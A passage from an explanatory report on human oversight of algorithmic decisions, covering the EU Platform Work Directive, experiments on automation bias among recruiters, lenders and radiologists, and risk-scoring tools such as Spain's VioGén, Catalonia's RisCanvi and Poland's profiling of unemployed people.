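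Article 10's evaluation is meant to cover that kind of question. Under Article 11, a platform that finds an infringing decision must also take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, a duty that Article 22 of the GDPR lacks. Such a rule would have required the lender that undercounted self-employed income to consider changing its software after the first reversed refusal. But the duty does not expressly require a platform to reopen similar past cases.

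Counting the results of individual reviews can reveal problems with the software. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of all respondents, were later cleared. The survey is self-reported and from outside the EU, so it does not give an error rate for European platforms. Still, a platform that reversed almost half its deactivations would have good reason to question the software before looking at the reviewers.

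The Directive calls for "regular" evaluation but allows gaps of up to two years, which is a long time for software that a company can change every week. Even then, the platform's duty to act depends on the evaluation finding a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of rights. Suppose the software suspends 6 per cent of night couriers and 2 per cent of day couriers, because restaurants are slower at night and the software counts the delay against the courier. That is unfair, but working at night is not a protected characteristic, so the platform might not have to change anything unless the suspensions also broke the couriers' contracts or another law.

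If most night couriers were migrants, the pattern could be indirect discrimination, but the platform might not know. Article 7 bars it from using automated systems to infer workers' ethnic origin, migration status, health or trade union membership. The preamble also advises against relying on workers' consent to process their data, because they may not be free to refuse. These protections against surveillance are sensible, but they make discrimination harder to measure, as with the airline passengers. A trade union could help by surveying its own members.

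### Who speaks for the workers

Workers' representatives must take part in the evaluation, and the platform must send them information about the results. They are entitled to detailed information about the systems before the platform introduces or changes them. Article 13 requires the platform to consult them on decisions likely to lead to new systems or substantial changes. They can bring in an expert where necessary, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. A union could therefore object to a rule such as Deliveroo's before it affected anyone.

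These rights are strongest for employees, but many platforms treat their workers as self-employed. The Directive defines "workers' representatives" as representatives of people with an employment relationship. Self-employed couriers still have the right to a human decision. Their representatives can receive information about the evaluation and request reviews where data protection is concerned, but they have no right to be consulted under Article 13 or to take part in the evaluation. If all of a platform's couriers are self-employed, there may be no workers' representatives to involve.

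The Directive's best-known rule therefore also affects oversight. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers are wrongly classified as self-employed, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. A courier who wins employee status would gain sick pay and holidays, and also count towards having representatives who can question the algorithm.

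Some self-employed people also lose the protection of Article 11, which does not apply to "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms. That regulation has its own complaint rules. A platform could argue that a self-employed driver who offers rides to consumers through its app is a business user. If that argument succeeded, the driver would keep Article 10's guarantee that a human decides on suspensions, but would have to use the earlier regulation to challenge the decision.

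### The platform still holds the data

Even a well-organised union depends for evidence on the platform, which keeps the logs, chooses which decisions to evaluate and largely decides what counts as an error. Article 10 entitles representatives to information on the evaluation but does not mention the records behind it. If the platform reported only that its overseers had confirmed 98 per cent of suspensions, the union would need those records to interpret the figure. The right to an expert applies to consultation on new or changed systems, so it may not help with a routine evaluation.

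The Directive gives workers some ways around this. Courts can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. Workers can also obtain the data their work generates, including ratings, free of charge, and have the platform send it directly to someone else. If several hundred couriers sent theirs to a union, the union could look for patterns itself. It would still lack data from couriers who did not take part, and perhaps the internal scores that led to the decisions.

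Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 of the Directive as far as they concern data protection, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. An overseer's dismissal looks more like a matter for labour inspectors or employment courts. The Directive requires the authorities to cooperate, but member states have to decide in national law who handles such a complaint.

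### Four countries on time

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites a count by the news site EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive.

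The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take them to the Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for being late with a separate directive that protects whistleblowers.

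The delay matters because a directive is addressed to governments. Until Germany passes a law implementing it, a courier in Berlin generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, and an overseer there lacks its protection from dismissal. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

National laws may also differ in strength. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour law when they implement the Directive, although the Directive forbids governments to use it as a reason to reduce protection. In Germany, subcontracting is a further problem. Many food couriers work for an intermediary, so a suspended courier may not know which company's employee made the decision. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a proposal from the Bundesrat,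 which represents the German states, to make platforms employ couriers directly. The Directive requires equal protection for workers hired through intermediaries but lets each country decide how to provide it.

### Other workplaces

The Directive does not apply to a warehouse that uses software to set its employees' pace, or to a shop that uses it to plan shifts, unless the company is also a digital labour platform. Yet many ordinary employers use such tools. The OECD uses the term "algorithmic management" for software that takes over all or part of a manager's work in assigning, monitoring or evaluating tasks. It has surveyed more than 6,000 managers about algorithmic management in countries including France, Germany and Japan, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026).

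EU plans for these workplaces are less definite. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose binding rules on algorithmic management for workers in general. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*, a page on its employment policies, refers to "algorithmic management guidance". Guidance could encourage employers to involve staff in evaluating their software, but it could not legally protect a warehouse supervisor from dismissal for overriding it. The AI Act will cover many of these systems from December 2027, because its high-risk list includes software that allocates work or evaluates employees. The supervisor will then be entitled to training and authority, but any protection for using that authority will have to come from national employment law.

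## Experiments with recruiters, lenders and doctors

The European rules on oversight assume that a person who understands a system's output and is free to reject it will reject only the bad output. Researchers can test this by giving people advice of known quality and recording whether they follow it. In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran such an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that these professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

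### Real applicants and real money

The researchers wanted choices with consequences, so they recruited real applicants. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries completed two tasks. In one, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, they borrowed 100 points, which an investment turned into 300, and decided how many, if any, to repay. On average, they solved 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

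The professionals then acted as employers or lenders. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair. An employer earned four points for every sum the chosen applicant had solved, minus a wage of 100 points, and a lender earned whatever the borrower had repaid. The researchers paid each professional for one of their choices, at €4.30 per 100 points. An employer whose applicant had solved 60 sums earned 140 points, or about €6.

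The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age group, nationality, education, income and "interview score". The score came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence, and nobody had interviewed the applicants. Before choosing, the professionals stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred, so the researchers could compare their choices with their preferences.

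In the experiment, one group of 460 people had no AI, a second of 474 had advice from a "fair" AI, and a third of 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality.

### How the software produced its advice

The researchers trained the software on the 528 applicants' results using random forests, a fairly simple type of model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The generic models used all six characteristics, and the fair models left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried a more sophisticated way of removing bias, but it didn't work well enough for both characteristics at once.

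Leaving them out reduced accuracy from about 92 to 85 per cent for lending and from 91 to 85 per cent for hiring. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had too few applicants to set some aside for a separate test. "Fair" has a narrow meaning here. Income can differ between men and women, so a model that never sees gender may still favour one group.

The screen showed a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics, from two pluses to two minuses, and an overall grade at the bottom. In one example, one applicant received two pluses for being a man and one plus for being German, while the other received two minuses for being a woman and one minus for being Italian. The grades came from LIME, a technique that estimates how much each characteristic contributed to a model's prediction. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

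The researchers told the generic group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair group that relying on theirs would not. The participants had much of what Article 14 of the AI Act requires for an overseer, including information about the system's limits, help in interpreting its output and the freedom to disregard it.

### Low adherence

When the software graded one applicant two levels above the other, the widest gap in the experiment, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more often, but found no difference.

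Ignoring the advice cost the participants money. The full report, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, compares the applicants they chose with those the software preferred:

| Group | Average result of chosen applicants | Average result of applicants the software preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |
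| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid |

Participants without AI chose applicants who averaged 59.1 sums or 109.1 points, so access to the software hardly helped. This looks like algorithm aversion.

Some participants may have distrusted the software, but others may simply not have tried very hard. Those without AI did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, and an employer who followed the generic AI every time would have gained only about 84 cents. The researchers excluded anyone who failed questions about the rules or finished in under five minutes, which makes carelessness less likely but doesn't rule it out.

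Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than the others. A bank that surveys its loan officers about their reliance on a score may therefore learn little about how they use it.

### How advice that people often rejected still changed the outcome

Participants without AI tended to favour women and Germans. According to Gaudeul and colleagues, the preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce the nationality bias.

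The evidence on nationality is firmer than that on gender. In the detailed results of their full report, Gaudeul and colleagues say only that both kinds of AI reduced the disadvantage for men, and that the generic AI's grades for gender had a marginal influence. In both accounts, the generic AI moved choices towards men, but the accounts differ on whether the shift was large enough to put women at a disadvantage.

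People can reject much of the advice they receive and still make more biased choices. Suppose recruiters compare 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman and, without software, choose 500 of each. The software then recommends the man every time, and the recruiters agree 55 per cent of the time, so they choose 550 men and 450 women. They have rejected 450 recommendations, but they would have needed to reject 500 to keep the result equal. A personnel department that looked only at the 45 per cent override rate would probably think its recruiters were very independent.

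The paper concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but the results better fit its introduction, which treats both as relevant. Aversion describes how little people followed the software overall. It doesn't show that they noticed which recommendations were discriminatory, since a person can distrust a system in general and still miss its particular mistakes.

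Participants who had said they preferred Italians were more likely to choose Italians, whichever AI they had. The researchers also tested a theory that accurate, unbiased advice could help a prejudiced employer discriminate more effectively. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and the employer will accept a loss of less than 2 points to hire a man. With perfect advice, the employer sees that the gap is only 1 and hires the man, but without it the employer might misjudge the gap as 3 and hire the woman. The experiment found no sign of this effect, as preferences had about as much influence with the AI as without it.

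### Whose interests the overseers served

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each and held group workshops with some of them. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer, and none expressed a willingness to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched the company's strategy. One asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

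They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without feedback, a loan officer who overrides a score cannot learn whether that was a good idea.

Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but the experiment gave participants a similar incentive by paying them for choosing applicants who performed well and nothing for fairness. In hiring, the applicants the generic AI preferred solved more sums than those the fair AI preferred, so a participant who wanted to earn as much as possible had a reason to accept the discrimination. A bank creates the same conflict if it asks officers to watch for discrimination but bases their bonuses only on repayments. The Platform Work Directive's protection from dismissal would not resolve this conflict, because it helps overseers who already want to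 disagree.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the Joint Research Centre's own team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and called for an integrated system of oversight.

### How far the results apply to real hiring and lending

The experiment is good evidence that explanations and a free choice are not enough to stop biased advice from influencing professionals, but much weaker evidence of how large that influence would be at a real bank or employer.

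The experiment was online, and its task of adding up numbers was not a real job. Employers earned only about €6 on average from their choices, and lenders about €4.40. In the workshops, participants said that the interview matters most in real recruitment and that they needed more context than the experiment gave them. Real recruiters can read a CV, speak to the applicant and consult a lawyer, but they also have a queue of vacancies and a manager. Their errors could therefore be larger or smaller than in the experiment.

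The researchers also left out pairs of applicants whose grades differed by more than two levels. People might have followed the software more often if its recommendation had strongly favored one applicant.

The data are from 2023, and the software gave each applicant a grade, whereas a current language model could write a persuasive paragraph about each one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

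### Radiologists who followed wrong advice

Medical experiments have found much stronger automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had made up the suggestions.

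The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

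Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the advice was wrong. The table compares right advice with wrong advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap is the benefit of right advice. The advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is probably much more often than with a product a hospital would buy, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to wrong advice but not how often they would receive it.

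A later experiment tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers the radiologists found fell from 71 to 39 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at the cancers less often and more briefly, which suggests that some of them never properly considered the evidence against the AI's advice. Asking them afterwards to justify agreeing with the AI would not have shown them that evidence.

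Experts may be better at catching an AI's false alarms than its misses. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers examine 20 brain scans for weak, bulging blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers judged 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. The groups were very small, but the difference from mammography makes sense. A false alarm directs an expert to a spot where they can see that nothing is wrong, while a missed cancer gives them no reason to look.

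The radiologists followed bad advice far more readily than the recruiters and lenders followed any advice. One likely reason is that the mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, whereas the Joint Research Centre's participants got no feedback on whether the software was right. Participants interviewed for the Centre's study also thought they could judge people better than software could, particularly on qualities that emerge in an interview. Radiologists may find it easier to believe that a computer can see something they have missed.

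Automation bias can affect recruiters too. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, but benefited from a lower-quality one. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If people pay less attention as software improves, overseers may catch a smaller share of a more accurate system's mistakes, even though it makes fewer of them.

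### Training, warnings and explanations

The AI Act relies on training and information to prepare overseers. The medical newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to spot its errors. They worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. These errors swayed the physicians despite their training.

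The trial shows that an employer can't assume that overseers who have attended a course are safe from automation bias. It can't support the newsletter's conclusion that better education is not the solution, because all 44 physicians had received the training and nobody knows whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Warnings often don't stop people from following bad AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even when told that the system was unreliable. The Joint Research Centre's participants knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Both findings support Laux and Ruschemeier's worry that a provider might merely notify overseers about automation bias, which wouldn't tell them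 which recommendations are wrong.

Explanations of an AI's output can mislead the people reviewing it. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, participants said they could judge how an applicant's characteristics fitted together, while the AI considered each one separately. But random forests can also take such combinations into account. Gaudeul and colleagues think their own explanations encouraged the mistake, because LIME reduces a complex model to a list of pluses and minuses. Participants were left mistaken about where the software was weak and where their own judgement was needed.

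In medicine, an explanation is often a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the result. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) warns that a plausible heatmap doesn't prove that the system reasoned that way, and doesn't prevent overreliance.

*AI bias may impair accuracy*, an article from the radiology society RSNA, reports other remedies that Dratsch suggested. Software could show how probable each output is, and hospitals could teach doctors how the software produces its outputs and make them feel accountable for their own decisions. These ideas are reasonable, but the mammography experiment did not test them.

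A more promising approach is to measure how the advice changes people's decisions. The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 scans correctly before seeing the AI's advice and 86 afterwards. The records might show that the AI corrected ten mistakes and caused four new ones, for a net gain of six. The hospital could then look for what those four had in common. The Dutch data protection authority suggests that reviewers decide some cases before seeing the algorithm's result, which would produce the same kind of evidence.

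### When people and software did better together

The case for human oversight requires only that people and the software together do better than either would alone, or at least better than people do now, even if people miss some errors. Some experiments support this.

In one randomised crossover study, 40 clinicians looked for tears in a knee ligament on 200 MRI scans, both with and without AI, in an order set by chance. The AI improved their diagnoses overall, but automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the mistakes they made with its help, and it affected clinicians at every level of expertise. A hospital would have good reason to use this software, but also to worry about how its doctors used it.

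The researchers then identified a range of AI outputs that was especially likely to mislead clinicians, and estimated that hiding those outputs would reduce automation bias by 41.7 per cent. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied a similar idea in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*. They used a second model to withhold predictions that were likely to be poor, partly because AI can be less accurate for some groups of patients. Doctors don't have to spot bad predictions that are withheld, but this only works if the second model can recognise them and the doctor can make the decision without the first model's advice.

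AI assistance does not guarantee better decisions. The thyroid review describes an experiment in which 20 operators used ultrasound with AI on the same five patients. Their recommendations on whether to take a tissue sample were 69.8 per cent accurate before they saw the AI's result and 69.2 per cent accurate afterwards. The AI's own accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on the operator, because the way a person holds the probe changes the image the software receives. Five patients are too few to support general conclusions about ultrasound, but the experiment shows that tests on ready-made images can miss this effect.

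The most encouraging evidence on discrimination comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can examine or skip. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025.

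They divided the women's selection rate by the men's, as in the earlier interview example, so a ratio below 1 means that women were less likely to be selected.

| Source of the candidates | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list and searched by hand | 0.81 |
| Recruiters' choices from the list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters' own searches after examining the list | 0.88 |
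| Both of these together | 0.85 |

Recruiters who examined the list contacted women and men more equally than the software or the other recruiters did. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software achieve more together than either does alone.

That conclusion needs some caution, because recruiters chose when to skip the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The ratio varies greatly between occupations. It was 0.59 for electricians and 1.39 for executives and board members. If recruiters skipped the list more often for electricians, the ratio when they skipped it would be lower even if the list had no effect. A recruiter with time to examine the list may also have had more time for the rest of the search.

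The improvement within the list is more convincing. For the vacancies where recruiters examined the list, the ratio was 0.71 for the software's top recommendations and 0.79 for the recruiters' choices from the list. Both figures cover the same vacancies, so a different mix of jobs can't explain the change.

Working conditions may explain why these recruiters corrected some of the bias while the Joint Research Centre's participants did not. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender in its search results, whereas the generic AI in the other study displayed a grade for gender. Jobindex's recruiters could also consider candidates outside the list, which put them in a better position than the staff who review air passenger matches, who see only the people the software has flagged.

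Time may also have mattered. The ratio rose from 0.73 for candidates whom recruiters only saw in the results to 0.78 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. It also varied from month to month. Kaya and Bogers think workload is a plausible reason, since Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods. Greater equality didn't seem to make recruiters' choices worse, since candidates were no less likely to respond positively.

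### Loss of skill

Jobindex's recruiters still search by hand, so they keep practising the skill they need to judge the software's recommendations. In other jobs, software may take over most of the work that gives people this practice.

A 2025 study from Poland suggests that skill can decline quickly. Four centres had introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

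The doctors may have become used to the AI pointing out adenomas and searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods. It also can't show whether the decline lasted. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to work with AI for several months and then tested all the doctors without it would give a clearer answer.

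The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* extends this concern to oversight in general. It argues that better software can weaken oversight, because people hand over more of their work and lose the expertise they need to check it. A lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any may stop noticing what a contract has left out. The article offers no new data, and the effect probably varies between jobs. Experts who are out of practice also differ from beginners who never learned the skill, and there is even less evidence about beginners.

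Its proposed remedy is to make people regularly work without the system, as pilots do when they fly without autopilot. For a bank, that could mean giving each loan officer some files without a score every month. This would take time, and some applicants might get a worse decision than the software would have recommended. But the bank would learn whether its officers could still assess an application themselves. Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary competence, but it doesn't specify how often a deployer should check that they still have it.

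## Police, prison and job-centre staff working with risk scores

In the experiments, the researchers knew which advice was wrong and could count how often people followed it. An authority that uses risk scores on real people often knows only how often its staff changed the result. Spanish police use VioGén to rate the danger to victims of domestic violence. Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to rate inmates, and Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories from 2014 to 2019. Officials could override the software in all three cases.

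### How VioGén rates a case

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer goes through a form with her and can also use witnesses, police databases and physical evidence. The ministry's 2018 book on the system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, lists 39 indicators, including the use of weapons, extreme jealousy, pregnancy, economic dependence on the man, and whether the woman thinks he could kill her.

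The officer marks each indicator as present or absent, and the software adds up the weighted answers. *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, gives the cut-offs for that version of the form. The ministry's book lists the protection police had to provide at each level.

| Score | Risk level | Examples of compulsory protection |
|---|---|---|
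| Up to 9.353 | Not appreciated | The same help as for anyone who reports a crime |
| Up to 21.886 | Low | A 24-hour police number and occasional phone calls |
| Up to 34.715 | Medium | Occasional checks at her home and workplace |
| Up to 45.284 | High | Frequent checks at her home and workplace |
| Above 45.284 | Extreme | Permanent police protection |

A woman who scores 21 gets phone calls, and one more ticked box could bring a patrol to her street. According to Eticas, the designers set the cut-offs so that few women in danger would fall into the lowest level and most serious cases would come out above medium. They also matched the levels to the resources that police had for protection. Eticas' later summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, claims that the system gives out only as many "extreme" scores as its resources allow. That goes further than the evidence,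 because resources were one of three criteria, but the levels do partly reflect police staffing as well as danger.

Once the form is complete, the officer sees a summary of the answers and the automatic risk level, and must either confirm that level or choose another and give reasons. According to Eticas, officers can raise the level but not lower it. Prosecutors and judges then receive the result.

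### Where the 95 per cent figure comes from

Officers keep the automatic level in about 95 per cent of cases. Both the Eticas audit and the ministry's book take this figure from a 2014 work by Zurita, which predates the form described above. Spanish officials gave The New York Times the same figure ten years later, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), The Star's reprint of the newspaper's investigation. Practice may hardly have changed in that time, or the officials may have been repeating the old figure.

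At one point the Eticas audit gives the figure as 95 per cent of *officers* rather than of cases, which would mean something different. If officers raise the risk score in 5 per cent of cases, a few of them may do so often and the rest never, or all of them may do so occasionally. A police chief would respond differently to each pattern.

The figure also leaves out any results that officers change by revising their answers on the form. The officer who reviews the risk level also fills in the form, and under the current rules can complete it again as often as necessary before the file goes to court. An officer who thinks "low" is wrong might look again at an ambiguous answer about threats and tick the box. The software then produces "medium", the officer confirms it, and the case counts as agreement.

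The answers can also be wrong without the officer realising. More than 80 per cent of the women Eticas interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. Many women are in shock when they report an assault and find it hard to understand the questions or answer clearly. The officer may then confirm a risk score based on wrong answers, even though the system calculated it correctly.

Some officers may also have too little time or training to disagree. Eticas cites Estévez Mendoza's observation that police relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload, although Eticas had no data on how this affected women's protection. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's two national police forces, had 654 officers in its specialist teams in 2017, far fewer than one per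 police station. Officers could also hesitate to raise a risk level because doing so commits colleagues to compulsory work.

### When the level was too low

In February 2018 Itziar P., a psychologist in Castellón, reported threats by her husband. She had recordings of him saying that they would all end up dead. According to AlgorithmWatch, VioGén produced a low risk level and the officer reported it. A judge then refused to stop him from seeing their two daughters, partly because of that risk level. Seven months later he killed both girls and himself.

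The officer could have raised the risk level, but the form did not assess the danger to children separately, so the officer would have had to notice a risk that the designers had not included in the calculation. The judge then received a police assessment that looked like independent support for refusing the mother's request.

The Star reports that 8 per cent of women at VioGén's lowest risk level and 14 per cent of those at low risk later reported further harm. Since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been at one of the two lowest levels.

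The score may still help identify women at higher risk. The two lowest levels accounted for about 87 per cent of active cases in 2021, according to Eticas, but only 56 per cent of the killings in the review. By a rough calculation, women at medium risk or above were killed at about five times the rate of the others. The true difference in danger is uncertain because the years do not match and police protection may have prevented some killings in the higher group. But the lower group was so large that more than half of the women killed came from it, and these women had been entitled to little protection.

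Spanish courts can hold the ministry responsible for a wrong assessment. In September 2020 the National High Court ordered it to pay compensation over a mistaken risk calculation, a judgment Estévez Mendoza discusses in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*.

### Changes to VioGén since 2019

In March 2019 the ministry began calculating the risk of a lethal attack separately and added alerts for cases involving children. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled, according to AlgorithmWatch, although they still made up less than 1 per cent of active cases in 2021.

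A larger revision, Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. It abolished the "not appreciated" risk level, partly because some women at that level had later suffered serious assaults. Officers can still raise the result but not lower it, and they must base the change on signs that the form does not cover. They must also tell the woman her level and the main reasons for it, in a way that leaves a record. Only 35 per cent of the women Eticas interviewed had known their score.

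After a killing or attempted killing, a specialist police unit must now add a report on the case to the system. The ministry can then learn from the worst failures, which an officer at a local station would rarely see. The reports do not change the software automatically, because the new version uses no machine learning and its cut-offs stay fixed until the ministry changes them. Ministerio del Interior's *Datos estadísticos* (2026) still uses the four remaining levels in its figures for May 2026.

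Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act will apply. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) considers VioGén likely to be high-risk because the Act's high-risk list includes police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, argues that neither VioGén nor RisCanvi is AI under the Act, because neither adapts after deployment. That reading is doubtful, since under the Act's definition an AI system "may" adapt but does not have to. If the Act does apply, its rules on overseers will eventually cover these officers.

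### RisCanvi: scores for prisoners

Catalonia's justice department introduced RisCanvi in 2009. Staff rate each inmate on 43 factors, including education, history of violence, mental health and addiction. The tool then estimates four kinds of risk: self-harm, violence inside the prison, escape or failure to return from leave, and violent reoffending. Euronews (2024) reports that it affected about 7,713 people as of 2022.

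The RisCanvi result can influence decisions on parole, but prison and justice professionals make the final decision and can disagree with it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* found that the professionals' evaluations seemed to match the algorithm's in "the great majority" of cases. That phrase could mean 80 per cent or 97, so the finding cannot be compared closely with the Spanish police figure.

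A mistaken high score in VioGén gives a woman more protection than she needs, but in the prison tool RisCanvi it can keep someone in prison who could safely have left. A mistaken low score in RisCanvi can put other people in danger. Prison staff therefore need to be able to lower scores as well as raise them, and a rule that only let them raise scores would be unfair to inmates.

Staff reassess every inmate every six months. Karimi Haghighi and Castillo (2021) modelled having staff reassess only the inmates whose risk was most likely to have changed, according to a model. Staff would do half as many assessments and miss about 14 per cent of changes. They could then spend longer on each assessment, but inmates whose changes were missed would keep outdated scores, with no one reviewing their files.

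The Catalan government commissioned an outside audit of RisCanvi in 2023 and published it in early 2024. According to Martínez Garay, the audit led to proposals to add machine learning to the system. Eticas and the human rights organisation Irídia separately audited RisCanvi by reverse engineering it. Eticas describes its report, *Automating (In)Justice*, as the first adversarial audit of an AI criminal justice system in Europe.

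### Poland's three categories of unemployed people

In May 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a score that divided unemployed people into three profiles by their "readiness" to work. The profile determined which help they could receive, such as training, an apprenticeship or job placement, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. Profile I covered 2 per cent of unemployed people, profile II 65 per cent and profile III 33 per cent.

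The software combined information such as disability and place of residence with answers from an interview. The counsellor's questions sounded open but had fixed lists of answers. For example, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, a question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. If a woman explained that she cared for her father and that the last bus left at six, the counsellor would have to decide which was the main obstacle, and that choice could affect her profile.

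*Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the list of answers from unemployed people to stop them from manipulating the result. This made the counsellor's judgement more important, because the unemployed person, who knew most about the answers, could not check or correct the ones the counsellor chose.

A counsellor could change the profile afterwards, but as with VioGén, counting those changes would miss any influence the counsellor had already had by choosing the answers. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, studied statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It called for a right to appeal against the profile and a firmer legal basis.

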